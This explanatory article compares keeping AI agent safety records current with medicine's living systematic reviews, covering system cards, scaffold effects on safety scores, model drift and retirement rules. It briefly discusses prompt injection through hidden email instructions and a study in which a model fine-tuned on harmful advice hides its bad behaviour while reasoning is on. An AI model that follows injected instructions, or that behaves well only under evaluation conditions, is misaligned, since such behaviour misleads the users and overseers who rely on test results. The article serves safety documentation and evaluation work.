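# Keeping safety documentation of AI agents up to date: lessons from living systematic reviews in medicine

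## What are agent safety records and living systematic reviews?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools with limited human involvement. Developers, regulators and outside researchers produce documents on what agents can do, which safeguards limit them and how they performed in tests. An agent record is any such document that somebody maintains. Keeping a record accurate is difficult because the agent's operator can swap the model, rewrite the instructions or connect a new tool, and the document will still describe the old setup until someone edits it.

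Medicine faced a similar problem earlier. Doctors and health officials rely on systematic reviews, which find, appraise and combine all the research on a question using a method stated in advance. These reviews go out of date as new trials appear. Since 2014, some research teams have responded with living systematic reviews, which they continually update as relevant new evidence becomes available. Anyone who has to keep an agent safety record current can learn from these teams' experience, including their many failures.

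### What an agent consists of

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an agent as a model working in a loop. The model plans a step, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until the task is complete or it needs a person's input.

The model is the trained network that does the reasoning and writes the text. The scaffold, which engineers also call the harness, is the software that gives the agent its prompts, tools, memory and permissions. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before any user request. Tools are the services the agent can operate, such as a mailbox or a web browser. In Anthropic's example, Claude can read a receipt without tools but cannot file it. Memory is the information the scaffold stores and later gives back to the model, such as notes on an unfinished job or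 files that persist across many sessions. Permissions determine which actions the agent may take on its own. Anthropic lets users mark each action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked, so a person can let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval for every invitation it sends.

Anthropic also counts the environment as a component, meaning where the agent runs and which files, websites and systems it can reach there. The same agent can reach different data on a company laptop than on a private phone.

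A hypothetical office agent reads an employee's email and books the employee's travel. Its tools are the mailbox, a calendar and a booking site. Its system prompt contains the company's travel rules, and its memory holds the employee's preferences, such as aisle seats and a hotel to avoid. It may read mail and look up flights on its own, but a person must approve every payment. The agent's record lists its tools, its safeguards (the approval step and a filter for malicious instructions hidden in incoming mail), and the results of tests in which staff sent it booking requests and emails containing such instructions. If the company then lets the agent pay for cheap fares without asking, the record is out of date even though the model has not changed, because the record still describes an approval step for every payment.

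A change to any part of an agent can change what it does. The evidence is fairly direct for the scaffold. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, cites a demonstration in which GPT-3.5 solved 48.1 per cent of the tasks in a programming test unaided and 95.1 per cent when developers ran it in an iterative loop, outperforming its successor, GPT-4, working without one.

Safety scores can change too, though less predictably. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models in three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds made almost no difference on average. The third, which splits a task into pieces for separate workers, raised one model's score on a flattery test and lowered another's on the same questions. Some of that change probably comes from how the scaffold reformats the questions, so the models' behavior may have changed less than their scores did. Still, a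 safety score from one configuration is weak evidence about another configuration.

The system prompt matters as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. The two products have the same model weights, the numbers that training produces, and differ only in their safeguards. Knowing only which model an agent uses is therefore not enough to understand the agent. Memory is harder to keep track of because it can change without a new release. Liu lists tampering with stored files as a risk of scaffolds, because altered notes continue to affect the agent's later behaviour.

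### The kinds of safety record

The model card is the shortest of the common formats. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a document of one to two pages to accompany a trained model, covering its intended uses, unsuitable uses, test results for different groups of people, and version. Their two worked examples were for models with a single narrow task, one detecting smiles and the other detecting toxic comments.

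A system card is a developer's published report on the testing, risks and safeguards of a model or product. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea. The argument for it is that risk arises from how data, model and product interact, so a card about the model alone will miss it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their leading models. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas of evaluation, including cyber capabilities and the safety of the model when it works as an agent. Developers sometimes revise these documents after release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding pair, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, came out on 9 June and has changelog entries for 11 and 25 June. Anthropic reported in the 11 June entry that it had changed how one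 of the safeguards behaved, and also corrected spelling and mislabelled charts.

The law lists what reports to a regulator must cover. The EU AI Act, for example, requires technical documentation of a system's intended purpose, design, data, tests, risk management and plans for monitoring after release. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) provides templates for this documentation and recommends keeping every version unchanged so that later readers can reconstruct past results.

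A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, say it was formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. They stress that it is a "through-life" document, which engineers start with the first development work and update until they decommission the system. They argue that researchers on advanced AI have mostly narrowed it to a justification for release. If they are right, AI developers have adopted the only format in this group that was designed to be kept up to date from the start, but without the updating. Updating is harder for AI, though. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that the practice developed around stable designs with known ways of failing, whereas an AI system's risks change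 with further training, scaffolding and the setting of use.

People outside the companies that make agents also keep safety records. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 fields of public information on each of 30 widely used agents, including who makes it, what tools it has, when it asks for approval and who has tested it. The researchers ran no tests of their own. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four sent substantive comments. Only four of the 30 agents had a system card specific to the agent, and for 25 the developers disclosed no internal safety results. So most agents on the market have little safety documentation to keep up to date. The index applied its selection criteria as of 31 December 2025. Unless someone keeps updating it, an index like this is a snapshot, a record that is true as of a stated date and not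 maintained afterwards.

### How a systematic review works

A systematic review starts from a question narrow enough to answer. Reviewers of treatments usually specify the population, the intervention, what they will compare it with, and the outcomes they will assess. For example, they might ask whether a certain drug, compared with usual care, lowers the number of deaths among people in hospital with COVID-19. The team writes its method in a protocol before it sees the results, which makes it harder to change the method to get a preferred answer.

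The team then runs a written query through research databases, trial registers and other sources, and notes the date it last searched each one. Reviewers screen the results against the eligibility criteria, first by title and abstract, then by full text. Two people often do this independently, because one person working alone will miss things. The reviewers then extract data on the patients, the treatment and the outcomes from the remaining studies.

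Appraisal is what most distinguishes a systematic review from a reading list. The reviewers judge each study's risk of bias, for instance by checking whether the patients who received the drug were healthier to begin with. The last step is synthesis. If the studies are similar enough, the reviewers combine the results in a meta-analysis, essentially a weighted average that gives more precise studies more weight. They report the combined estimate with a margin of uncertainty and state how much readers should trust the evidence as a whole.

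### What the living version adds

In *Living Systematic Reviews*, Elliott, Turner and colleagues (2014) first proposed the living systematic review, a high-quality online summary that its authors update as new research becomes available. They proposed it because ordinary reviews took a long time to appear and few teams updated them promptly. They acknowledged that the Oxford Database of Perinatal Trials had the same aim earlier.

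The living systematic review that Elliott and colleagues propose differs from an ordinary review in four ways. It is a persistent online document that changes over time rather than a fixed report. The work is moderate and continuous instead of coming in intense bursts, with search results feeding steadily into screening, extraction and analysis. The team must continue and preserve its institutional memory as members join and leave. Finally, the statistics must account for repeated analyses, because simply rerunning the same significance test after every new trial raises the chance of a false positive. As remedies, Elliott and colleagues discuss formal sequential methods, which control for the repeated tests, and Bayesian methods, which start from a cautious prior estimate and update it with the data.

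They also matched the amount of checking to the size of the change. If a search finds nothing new, the authors change only the date of the last search. If new studies barely change the estimates, a light editorial check is enough. A material change, one large enough to alter a conclusion that readers rely on, needs a fast but full peer review.

*Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)* (Akl, Khabsa et al., 2024), the reporting standard for living systematic reviews, supplies much of the current vocabulary. A review is in living mode while its team carries on surveillance, the regular search for new evidence, and updates the review at preset intervals or after an update trigger, an event that starts an update under a rule set in advance. Retirement is the decision to stop maintaining the review in this way, and the team should announce it. Between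 versions, a dated status notice can tell readers whether the review is current, being updated or retired. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini et al., 2026) distinguishes living reviews from similar formats. A team revises an "updated" review from time to time without continuous surveillance, so a review can go through several editions without ever being living. A rapid review puts speed ahead of comprehensive updating.

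Few teams took up the idea at first. In one early pilot, on traumatic brain injury, reviewers repeated their searches every three months and posted updates in the supplementary material of the published review, according to *The currency, completeness and quality of systematic reviews of acute management*. Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews, also ran pilots, and the World Health Organization adopted living guidance on maternal and perinatal health in 2019.

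The COVID-19 pandemic led to many more living reviews. Natarajan and colleagues date the first one on COVID-19 to April 2020, and Akl and colleagues note that more living reviews came out in 2020 and 2021 than in all the years before. The Pan American Health Organization's review of COVID-19 treatments shows what a sustained living review can achieve. It began with 18 treatments and 44 studies, and after 48 updates it covered 305 treatments and 924 randomised trials. Many other teams used the label but did much less, and more than half of the series in one survey of the field had not been updated at the time of the survey.

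### Matching the two

The steps of a review carry over to an agent record by analogy. For the invented office agent they would look like this:

| Step | Systematic review | Record of the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this treatment work, for whom, compared with what? | Is this configuration safe enough to read mail and book travel? |
| Search | Research databases and trial registers | Model release notes, changes to prompts, tools and permissions, incident reports, new tests |
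| Screening | Does the study meet the criteria? | Could this change or finding affect anything in the record? |
| Data extraction | Patients, treatment, outcomes | Model version, tools, permissions, test conditions, scores |
| Appraisal | Risk of bias in each study | Who ran the test, and on the agent as the company uses it? |
| Synthesis | Combined estimate and its certainty | A judgement on what the agent can do and whether the safeguards hold |
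| Publication | A new version with the date of the last search | A new version with its date and the configuration it describes |

Agent safety records resemble living systematic reviews least at the synthesis step. A drug usually stays the same, so reviewers can combine a sound trial from ten years ago with newer ones. Natarajan and colleagues mention an exception, antibody treatments for COVID-19 whose effectiveness changed as the virus did. Old results become outdated more often for agents. When the office agent gets a new model, the keeper of its record cannot simply average the old test results with the new ones, because the old ones describe a system that no longer runs. Somebody has to decide which tests still apply and repeat the rest.

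Appraisal also differs, because reviewers in medicine mostly judge other people's studies, while a developer that writes a system card largely judges its own. Anthropic, for example, states that it ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house.

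## How fast do reviews and agent records go out of date, and why?

Medicine has a fairly good estimate of how long a systematic review stays current. No comparable estimate exists for agent records, because nobody seems to have followed a sample of them over time. Researchers have instead measured how much a model's behaviour shifts when the software around it changes or the provider updates it over time.

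### How long a review lasts

Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007), in *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?*, followed 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005. Each review assessed a specific drug, device or procedure and included only randomised or quasi-randomised trials. The typical review covered 13 studies and about 2,700 participants in total. They looked for later evidence on each topic and noted when, if ever, it became important enough to warrant an update. They then used survival analysis, which statisticians use to estimate how long patients live after a diagnosis, to estimate how long reviews lasted before the first signal for updating appeared.

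The researchers added new trials to the old meta-analysis and counted it as a signal if the result gained or lost statistical significance, or if the size of the effect changed by at least half. They did this only for deaths and for the outcomes that the original review had called primary. *Definitions and Criteria for Signals for Updating Systematic Reviews* (2007), the supplement with the exact rules, gives the example of a treatment that first seems to cut the risk of death by 30 per cent but, once the new trials are added, by only 10 per cent, which counts as a signal. A change in p-value from 0.041 to 0.059 does not count, even though it crosses the usual threshold of 0.05, because both results are borderline.

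The researchers also took qualitative signals from large new trials, newer meta-analyses, guidelines and textbooks. They placed each conclusion on a five-point scale from "definitely effective" to "definitely ineffective". A move of one position was a major change, and a move of two was potentially invalidating, meaning that the organisation behind the review would want to retract it until somebody could update it. Evidence of serious harm, or of a clearly better treatment, was also potentially invalidating. All of these rules pick out material changes, so a review that missed a dozen new trials would still count as current if it gave doctors the right answer.

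Signals appeared for 57 per cent of the reviews, and median survival was 5.5 years (95 per cent confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6). A signal appeared within two years for 23 per cent of reviews and within one year for 15 per cent, and 7 per cent were already out of date when published. Reviews on cardiovascular topics reached a signal at 2.7 times the rate of the others. Reviews whose original trials had disagreed did so at about twice the rate.

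The 7 per cent reflects how long a review takes to produce. After the team stops searching, it still has to analyse the results, write the review, and wait for peer reviewers and a journal. When Shojania and colleagues counted from the end of the search instead of from publication, they found that only 4 per cent of reviews had a signal within one year and 11 per cent within two. Much of the early ageing was therefore due to production delay. *Searching and reporting in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews* found a median gap of 20 months between the last search and publication at the Campbell Collaboration, which produces systematic reviews mainly on social policy.

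These survival figures come from good reviews of medical treatments from about two decades ago, and no specialists in the topics helped to judge whether an update was needed. Reviews in fields with a high rate of publication probably go out of date faster. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites an estimate of just under three years for such fields. It also describes an update of a review on nerve pain in animals, where a search three years after the first one returned 11,000 new publications to screen.

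Reviews have not been updated as fast as they go out of date. *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* found that 63 per cent of 8,141 Cochrane reviews of interventions had never been updated, although some were presumably too recent to need it. For those that had been updated, the median time to an update was 57 months.

### What researchers have measured about agents

Gringras provides the best numbers on how changing the scaffold affects a safety score. Gringras tested six models in their February 2026 versions, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, on the same questions in four set-ups. The baseline was a plain request to the model. In the ReAct set-up, the model alternated between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent set-up, a second copy of the model criticised the first answer, and the first copy could revise it once. The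 map-reduce set-up split each question into parts, gave the parts to separate workers and combined their results.

The questions came from four benchmarks covering social bias, common misconceptions, the refusal of harmful and harmless requests, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to think. Gringras registered the hypotheses in advance and analysed 60,112 scored answers.

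| Set-up | Safe answers, all models and benchmarks | Non-sycophantic answers, Claude Opus 4.6 | Non-sycophantic answers, Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 75.9% | 49.0% | 11.0% |
| ReAct | 75.1% | 47.2% | 10.8% |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | 50.2% | 15.6% |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | 32.2% | 29.8% |

For ReAct and multi-agent, the average change was within two percentage points, a margin that Gringras had set beforehand as too small to matter. Some scaffold changes therefore leave an old average in an agent record roughly valid. But the averages hide differences between models and between types of question. Adding the critic lowered GPT-5.2's overall score by 3.9 points and raised Llama 4's by 3.8. On the bias questions, the critic made the models slightly better at answering "unknown" when the passage did not contain the answer (from 96.8 to 98.6 per cent correct), but much worse at answering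 correctly when it did (from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent).

The map-reduce result is harder to interpret because most of the workers never saw the answer options of the multiple-choice questions. When Gringras restored the options on a sample of 200 questions, four of the five models tested regained between 40 and 91 per cent of what they had lost, and Llama 4 regained nothing. Some of the drop is therefore due to a flaw in the test, but a record keeper would have to measure again whatever the cause.

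The study covers fairly mild safety properties and leaves out dangerous capabilities such as help with cyberattacks. Its main scaffolds are also simpler than commercial products. Because it compares the set-ups at a single point in time, a record keeper can use it to estimate how far a score might move after a scaffold change, but not how often such changes happen.

For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 builders of software engineering agents at 12 organisations between February and May 2026, and then surveyed 80 practitioners. One recurring complaint, which the researchers named "change nothing, change everything", was that an agent starts to plan or use its tools differently after the provider updates the model, even though the team has left its code, prompts and tools alone. One builder said that a new model version "may cause the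 whole system to regress or improve".

Records can also go out of date because models improve. Some teams had written fallback rules around the weaknesses of an earlier model. These rules then held back the stronger model, so the teams had to rebuild the scaffold. After such a rebuild, a record that describes the old rules is out of date even if the agent has become safer. Another interviewee described switching models again within days because an updated one had overtaken the team's choice.

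Tests also go out of date. One interviewee told Lyu and colleagues that public benchmarks stopped being a useful reference within about three months, because developers optimise for them. The interviewees were describing their own products, and 15 of the 20 worked at large technology companies. The interviews are good evidence that updates can change an agent's behaviour, but they give little indication of how often, because the researchers did not count.

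A few studies have tested the same model service on different dates. The best known of the early ones, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent between its March and June 2023 versions. GPT-3.5 improved on the same questions. Those models are now only of historical interest, but similar results have continued to appear.

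*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared results for ChatGPT-5 from mid-August with results from early October. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much negative as positive behaviour in test conversations, and by October the balance had reversed by a similar factor. ChatGPT-4o stayed about the same over the period, which makes it less likely, though still possible, that a difference in the testing explains the reversal.

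*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an even shorter interval. An experiment on a dated version of GPT-4o showed a strong effect in May 2026 and none when the researchers repeated it in June. They conclude that only an unannounced update could explain this. That seems too confident for one case with eight runs a month, since a fault in the set-up might also produce eight results of exactly zero.

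Drift studies are easy to over-interpret because models give different answers to the same question even when they haven't changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes database code that passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests that something had changed in the provider's infrastructure. Ordinary randomness would also explain the failure. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) argues that most work on drift lacks the error analysis needed to distinguish real change from randomness. Kaplan proposes first comparing two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how much apparent drift is noise.

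Kaplan trained two small open models further on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. One could reason step by step before answering. With reasoning switched on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, it behaved worse as the harmful share rose. Operators sometimes shorten or disable reasoning to save money, and this change can invalidate a safety result, at least in a model whose training has gone wrong in this way. Kaplan induced the harmful behavior deliberately, and the experiment does not show how common it is in commercial models.

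*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) states that major model updates rarely lead to matching updates in the documentation. If so, record drift, the growing gap between an agent's record and its current behavior, must be common. The paper scored how complete the documentation was but did not track it over time, so its claim about updates is an informed impression rather than a measured rate.

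### Evidence that accumulates and evidence that expires

A review goes out of date mainly because evidence accumulates. A drug's effect is fairly stable, so every sound trial measures the same quantity, and each new trial makes the estimate more precise or corrects it. If one trial estimates the effect with variance v, k such trials together estimate it with variance v/k. An outdated review is incomplete, but the results of the trials in it still apply to the drug.

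An agent record goes out of date mainly because the agent changes. Suppose the keeper of the office agent's record sends it 900 emails with malicious instructions hidden in them, and the agent ignores the instructions in 95 per cent of cases. The company then changes the model. The keeper sends 100 more emails, and the new version ignores the instructions in 70 per cent of cases. Pooling the two sets, as a simple meta-analysis would, gives 92.5 per cent, with a margin of error under two points. Neither version performed at that rate, and the current version's rate is more than 20 points lower. More tests of the old version would have moved the pooled figure even further from the current version's rate.

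A statistician would notice that the two sets disagree and would refuse to pool them, but only after somebody has run the second set. Until then, the record contains a single precise number and nothing that contradicts it.

A review team that searches the databases and finds no new trials has good reason to think its review is still current. Someone who maintains an agent record can't conclude the same from a lack of new test results, because the agent may have changed in the meantime. They have to monitor the agent as well as the research about it.

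Some evidence about agents still holds after the agent changes. In Gringras's experiment, average scores hardly changed under two of the three scaffolds. A collection of malicious emails also remains useful for testing a replacement model, although the old model's scores on it do not.

In medicine, too, a review can lose its value because its question is outdated, even if the old trials are still accurate. Shojania and colleagues counted the arrival of a much better treatment as a signal that a review was out of date, because few doctors then need the old trials. *Maintaining relevance in HIV systematic reviews* found that outdated topics were by far the most common reason why Cochrane discontinued reviews on HIV.

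### The antibody exception

The antibody treatments for COVID-19 are a harder test of the distinction because the measurements themselves stopped applying. These antibodies work by attaching to a particular part of the virus, and a mutation in that part can prevent them from attaching. Natarajan and colleagues list variants, clinical settings and how doctors used the antibodies as reasons their effectiveness changed. A trial from early in the pandemic could be large, well run and free of bias, and still be a poor guide for a patient who caught a later variant. Pooling it with later trials without regard to the variant would be the same mistake as averaging the scores of two different models.

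Other COVID-19 treatments had less of this problem. Steroids, for example, dampen the patient's own immune reaction, so there is less reason to expect a mutation in the virus to change their effect. In a living review that covered both kinds of treatment, as the Pan American Health Organization's did, some evidence would have gone out of date as the virus mutated, while some could still be combined with newer results.

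So the important difference is how much the thing under study changes, not whether it belongs to medicine or AI. Most drug trials study things that change little, agents change a lot, and the antibodies are somewhere in between. This makes medicine's experience more useful for agents than it first appears, though only a small part of that experience concerns things that change.

The antibody case was also easier than the agent case in two respects. First, laboratories sequenced the virus and named its variants, so reviewers could know that the target had changed. A model provider can make a change without announcing it, and then, as *Silent Updates* (2026) points out, the system in the compliance documents may not be the one customers are using. Second, the antibody stayed the same while the virus changed, whereas several parts of an agent can change in the same week.

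### An illustration: how often would a record be current?

A simple calculation shows how the rate of change and the frequency of updating combine. It uses an assumed rate of change for the agent, not a measured one.

Suppose that material changes arrive at random at an average rate of λ per month, and that the keeper refreshes the record every T months. Immediately after a refresh the record is current. It is still current t months later only if no material change has arrived in the meantime, and the probability of that is e^(−λt). Averaging this probability over the whole interval from 0 to T gives the share of time for which the record is current:

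(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

If an agent's model, its instructions, and its tools and permissions each change materially twice a year, the agent has one material change every two months, so λ is 0.5. With monthly refreshes, the formula gives (1 − e^(−0.5))/0.5, or about 79 per cent. With six-monthly refreshes, it gives (1 − e^(−3))/3, or about 32 per cent.

The same formula works for reviews. Shojania and colleagues found a median survival of 5.5 years, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.0105 a month if the rate is constant.

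| Time between refreshes | Agent record, λ = 0.5 (assumed) | Systematic review, λ = 0.0105 (from median survival) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 79% | 99% |
| 3 months | 52% | 98% |
| 6 months | 32% | 97% |
| 1 year | 17% | 94% |
| 2 years | 8% | 88% |

On these numbers, an agent record would need updating about every eight days to be current as much of the time as a review that is updated yearly. A snapshot such as the AI Agent Index becomes less likely to be right about any particular agent as time passes.

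The calculation assumes that changes arrive independently and at a constant rate. This is roughly true of reviews. A constant rate with a median of 5.5 years would put 12 per cent of reviews out of date within one year and 22 per cent within two, and the observed figures were 15 and 23 per cent. The assumption is more doubtful for agents, because their changes probably come in clusters. A team that adopts a new model is likely to rewrite the prompts at the same time. If changes always came in pairs, an average of 0.5 changes a month would mean only one disruption every four months, and the record would be current 88 per cent of the time if refreshed monthly and 52 per cent if refreshed every six months.

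The value of λ is the weakest part of the formula. A few of the studies above found large changes within one or two months, but researchers who find drift are more likely to write it up than researchers who find none, so these studies probably overstate how often drift happens. The formula also treats a whole record as either current or out of date, but a new booking tool might invalidate one page of the office agent's record and leave the rest accurate.

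Finally, the calculation assumes that a refresh takes no time. If testing and writing take d months, the record describes the agent as it was d months before publication, and the result must be multiplied by e^(−λd). With λ at 0.5, a one-month delay reduces the figure for monthly refreshes from 79 to 48 per cent, slightly worse than refreshing every three months with no delay.

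## Which records are worth keeping up continuously, and when should upkeep end?

Even if agent records can go out of date within weeks, not all of them necessarily need to be living. In guidance for its own teams, Cochrane (2019) recommends living mode for only some medical reviews, and possibly for only part of each review's life. It treats living mode as a way of updating a review, so a team can move the same review into living mode and out again.

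### Medicine's tests for starting

Cochrane sets three conditions for keeping a review continuously up to date, all of which must hold: the question is a priority for decision-makers, the existing evidence leaves important uncertainty, and research that could change the conclusions is expected. A team can judge priority by checking how often people download or cite the existing review. It can judge uncertainty with GRADE, which rates the certainty of the evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. It can find upcoming research in registers of ongoing trials.

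The Australian Living Evidence Consortium's *The Living Guidelines Handbook* (2022) applies much the same conditions to clinical guidelines, which turn the evidence into recommendations for doctors. It also gives examples of topics that don't meet the conditions. Statins for preventing heart disease matter a great deal, but the evidence is so solid that only a very large, high-quality trial could change the advice. For rare diseases, few new studies are likely. In either case, a team that searched every month would spend money and find little.

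A topic that meets all three conditions is still a bad candidate if nobody can do the work. Cochrane asks whether the team has a project manager, a search specialist and at least two people to screen the results every month, and whether its editors have enough resources too. It suspected that continuous updating might be more efficient than occasional large updates for some topics, but nobody had compared the two, so it advised teams to be conservative.

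Researchers at the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute, and partner institutions produced two living reviews on COVID-19 vaccines for the country's vaccination committee. They then extended the tests above, combining what they had learned with earlier criteria into a list of five needs and two tests of feasibility (Külper-Schiek, Thielemann et al., 2024, *Needs and feasibility of living systematic reviews (LSRs)*). The right-hand column below adapts the list to agents by analogy.

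| German criterion | Counterpart for an agent record |
|---|---|
| Relevance of the question | How many people rely on the record, and how much harm could a wrong entry do? |
| Certainty of the evidence at the start | How well do existing tests cover the agent as people use it now? |
| Expected need to adapt the question | Will the agent get new tools, users or tasks? |
| Expected new evidence | Are changes to the agent, new tests or incident reports likely? |
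| Expected impact of that evidence | Could they change the conclusion about safety? |
| Sufficient staff | Can someone monitor the agent and repeat the tests? |
| Results in time for decisions | Will the new version be ready before the operator decides whether to deploy the change? |

Two of these criteria go beyond Cochrane's conditions and seem especially useful for agents. The first is that the question is expected to change. When the office agent gets a payment tool, its record has to cover a new question, and more evidence on the old one won't help. The second is timing, because a safety assessment that arrives after the new model has gone live cannot inform the decision to use it. The list is sensible, but it comes from experience with one kind of vaccine. Külper-Schiek and colleagues did not formally validate it, and nobody has shown that it picks the right reviews.

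The condition about uncertainty needs the most adjustment. In medicine, high certainty is a reason to stop looking for new evidence. Certainty about an agent applies to only one configuration, so the keeper should ask how easily an expected change could overturn the conclusion. Suppose the record states that the office agent cannot spend money without a person's approval. If the booking site enforces that limit, the statement stays true when the company changes the model. A statement that the agent ignores 95 per cent of malicious instructions depends on the model's behaviour, so the same change may make it false.

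### Three agents

A commercial agent that millions of people use to read mail, browse the web and buy things meets every condition for continuous upkeep. Businesses and regulators make decisions based on its record, its developer changes it often, and its safety depends partly on how the model behaves. The developer also has the access and staff to keep the record current.

An outside group might not be able to keep every agent's record current, because it would have to learn about changes from whatever the developer publishes, and few companies gave substantive comments on their entries in the AI Agent Index. The group might do better to follow two or three important agents closely and publish snapshots of the rest.

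Even for this agent, only part of the record needs frequent attention. The Australian Living Evidence Consortium treats each recommendation as a separate unit for updating, so one guideline can contain both living and static recommendations, and the living ones can have different schedules. An agent record could work the same way. The pages on permissions and on resistance to malicious instructions might need checking after every release, while the page on the company behind the agent might need only a yearly check.

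A narrow internal tool is a much weaker candidate for continuous upkeep. One example is an agent that sorts invoices into folders for six accountants and has no permission to pay, send or delete anything. The provider may update its model every month, so there may be plenty of new evidence, but very little depends on it because the likely harm is a misfiled invoice. A dated snapshot is enough as long as the tool stays narrow. If the accountants want the agent to start paying invoices, somebody should reassess it and probably move its record into living mode before it gets that permission.

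The third agent will go out of service in two months. Fewer people need its record each week, but the remaining users can still be harmed. Whether to keep updating the record depends mostly on whether the operator freezes the agent until the shutdown. At the rate assumed earlier, 0.5 material changes a month, the probability of at least one change before then is 1 − e^(−1), or 63 per cent. If a freeze cuts the rate to 0.05 a month, the probability falls to 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10 per cent. A final snapshot is then reasonable, provided somebody still reads the incident reports. If the operator keeps changing the agent, the record should stay in living mode to the end. However, a freeze may delay security fixes.

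### The case for dated snapshots

For many agents, a snapshot is the better choice. It takes less work, because a team only has to do it once, and it is easier to cite, because everyone who follows the citation finds the same text. Citation has been a problem for living reviews. When Cochrane wrote its guidance, it published each update as a separate publication with its own identifier, which split a review's citations across its versions.

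Snapshots also make comparison easier. The AI Agent Index describes 30 agents using the same fields and the same cut-off date. If entries were updated on different schedules, a reader might compare one agent as of January with another as of June, and mistake general progress between those dates for a difference between the products.

Age alone is also not a good reason to dismiss a document. Stokes, Sutcliffe and Thomas (2023), in *Is a one-size-fits-all '12-month rule' appropriate*, question the practice of rejecting systematic reviews because the last search was a year or more before submission. The survival figures from Shojania and colleagues support them, since most reviews stay current for far longer than a year. A year-old snapshot of an agent is much less likely to describe the current product, but it can still be an accurate account of the old version, which is what someone investigating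 a year-old incident needs.

Readers may mistake an old snapshot for a current one. Organisations that publish guidelines often set an expiry date to prevent this. Larkin, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Retiring a clinical guideline*, examined 16 handbooks from such organisations and found that most require a decision on whether to update, refresh or retire a guideline about five to ten years after publication. The American College of Physicians considers its guidelines automatically withdrawn after five years.

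Five years would be far too long to rely on an agent record without updating it. If reviews go out of date at the constant rate estimated earlier, about 53 per cent are still current after five years. With 0.5 material changes a month, the share of agent records still current falls to the same level in about five and a half weeks. Hardly anyone could reissue a snapshot that often. It would be more practical to state which model version, tools and permissions the snapshot covers, and to declare it expired when any of them changes. A fixed expiry date would still be useful because a provider may change the model without telling anyone.

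The Endocrine Society, an international body for hormone specialists, decided that elapsed time should not be a firm criterion for retiring a guideline. According to Larkin and colleagues, it now assesses each guideline every year, and in 2021 it approved the retirement of four without immediate replacements.

### When medicine retires a living review

Murad and colleagues (2023), in *Proposed triggers for retiring a living systematic review*, start from the fact that no team can update a review forever. They propose four triggers for retirement:

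- The evidence has become conclusive for the outcomes that people need in order to decide. Murad and colleagues would judge this by GRADE certainty, which also takes account of problems such as bias and conflicting results, and not by statistics alone.
- The question has become less relevant to decisions. Patients, health professionals, policymakers and researchers should all have a say in this.
- Nobody expects new studies on the topic.
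- The resources for updating have run out.

They applied the approach to their own living review of drugs given after surgery to people at high risk of their kidney cancer returning. They published a final update and took the review out of living mode.

Apart from the lack of resources, these triggers are the reverse of the conditions for starting, so teams can plan for retirement from the first day. Cochrane tells its teams to put the reasons for stopping in the protocol and to reconsider living mode every year. Under the reporting standard by Akl and colleagues, authors should state their retirement plan or say that they have none. *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* describes several ways to set the end point. Some COVID-19 teams named a month in advance, and another planned to stop when new evidence became unlikely. At the *BMJ*, editors and authors assess after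 two years whether to continue a living review.

Of the reasons to end upkeep, teams have the least control over running out of money, but they can still prepare for it. *Respiratory and Cardiovascular Health Effects of e-Cigarette Substitution*, a protocol for two living reviews, gives September 2023 as the end of the team's funding. The researchers planned to look for new funding first. If that failed, they would ask at least two members to volunteer for one more year of updates and a final revision. If nobody could, they would publish a last version as an ordinary systematic review. Few teams seem to carry out such plans publicly, since *The life and death of living systematic reviews* (2023) found no retirement notice in any review it surveyed.

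Even in medicine, it is hard to judge when evidence is conclusive. *When is the evidence conclusive?* (Babić, Poklepović Peričić and colleagues, 2022) examined 40 reviews that Cochrane had labelled stable or closed, meaning they needed no more updates. Of the 191 outcomes in the reviews' summary tables, 70 per cent had evidence of low or very low certainty. None of the reviews stated in its text that the evidence was sufficient or that updating should stop, and the researchers found no pattern in the reasons for closing them.

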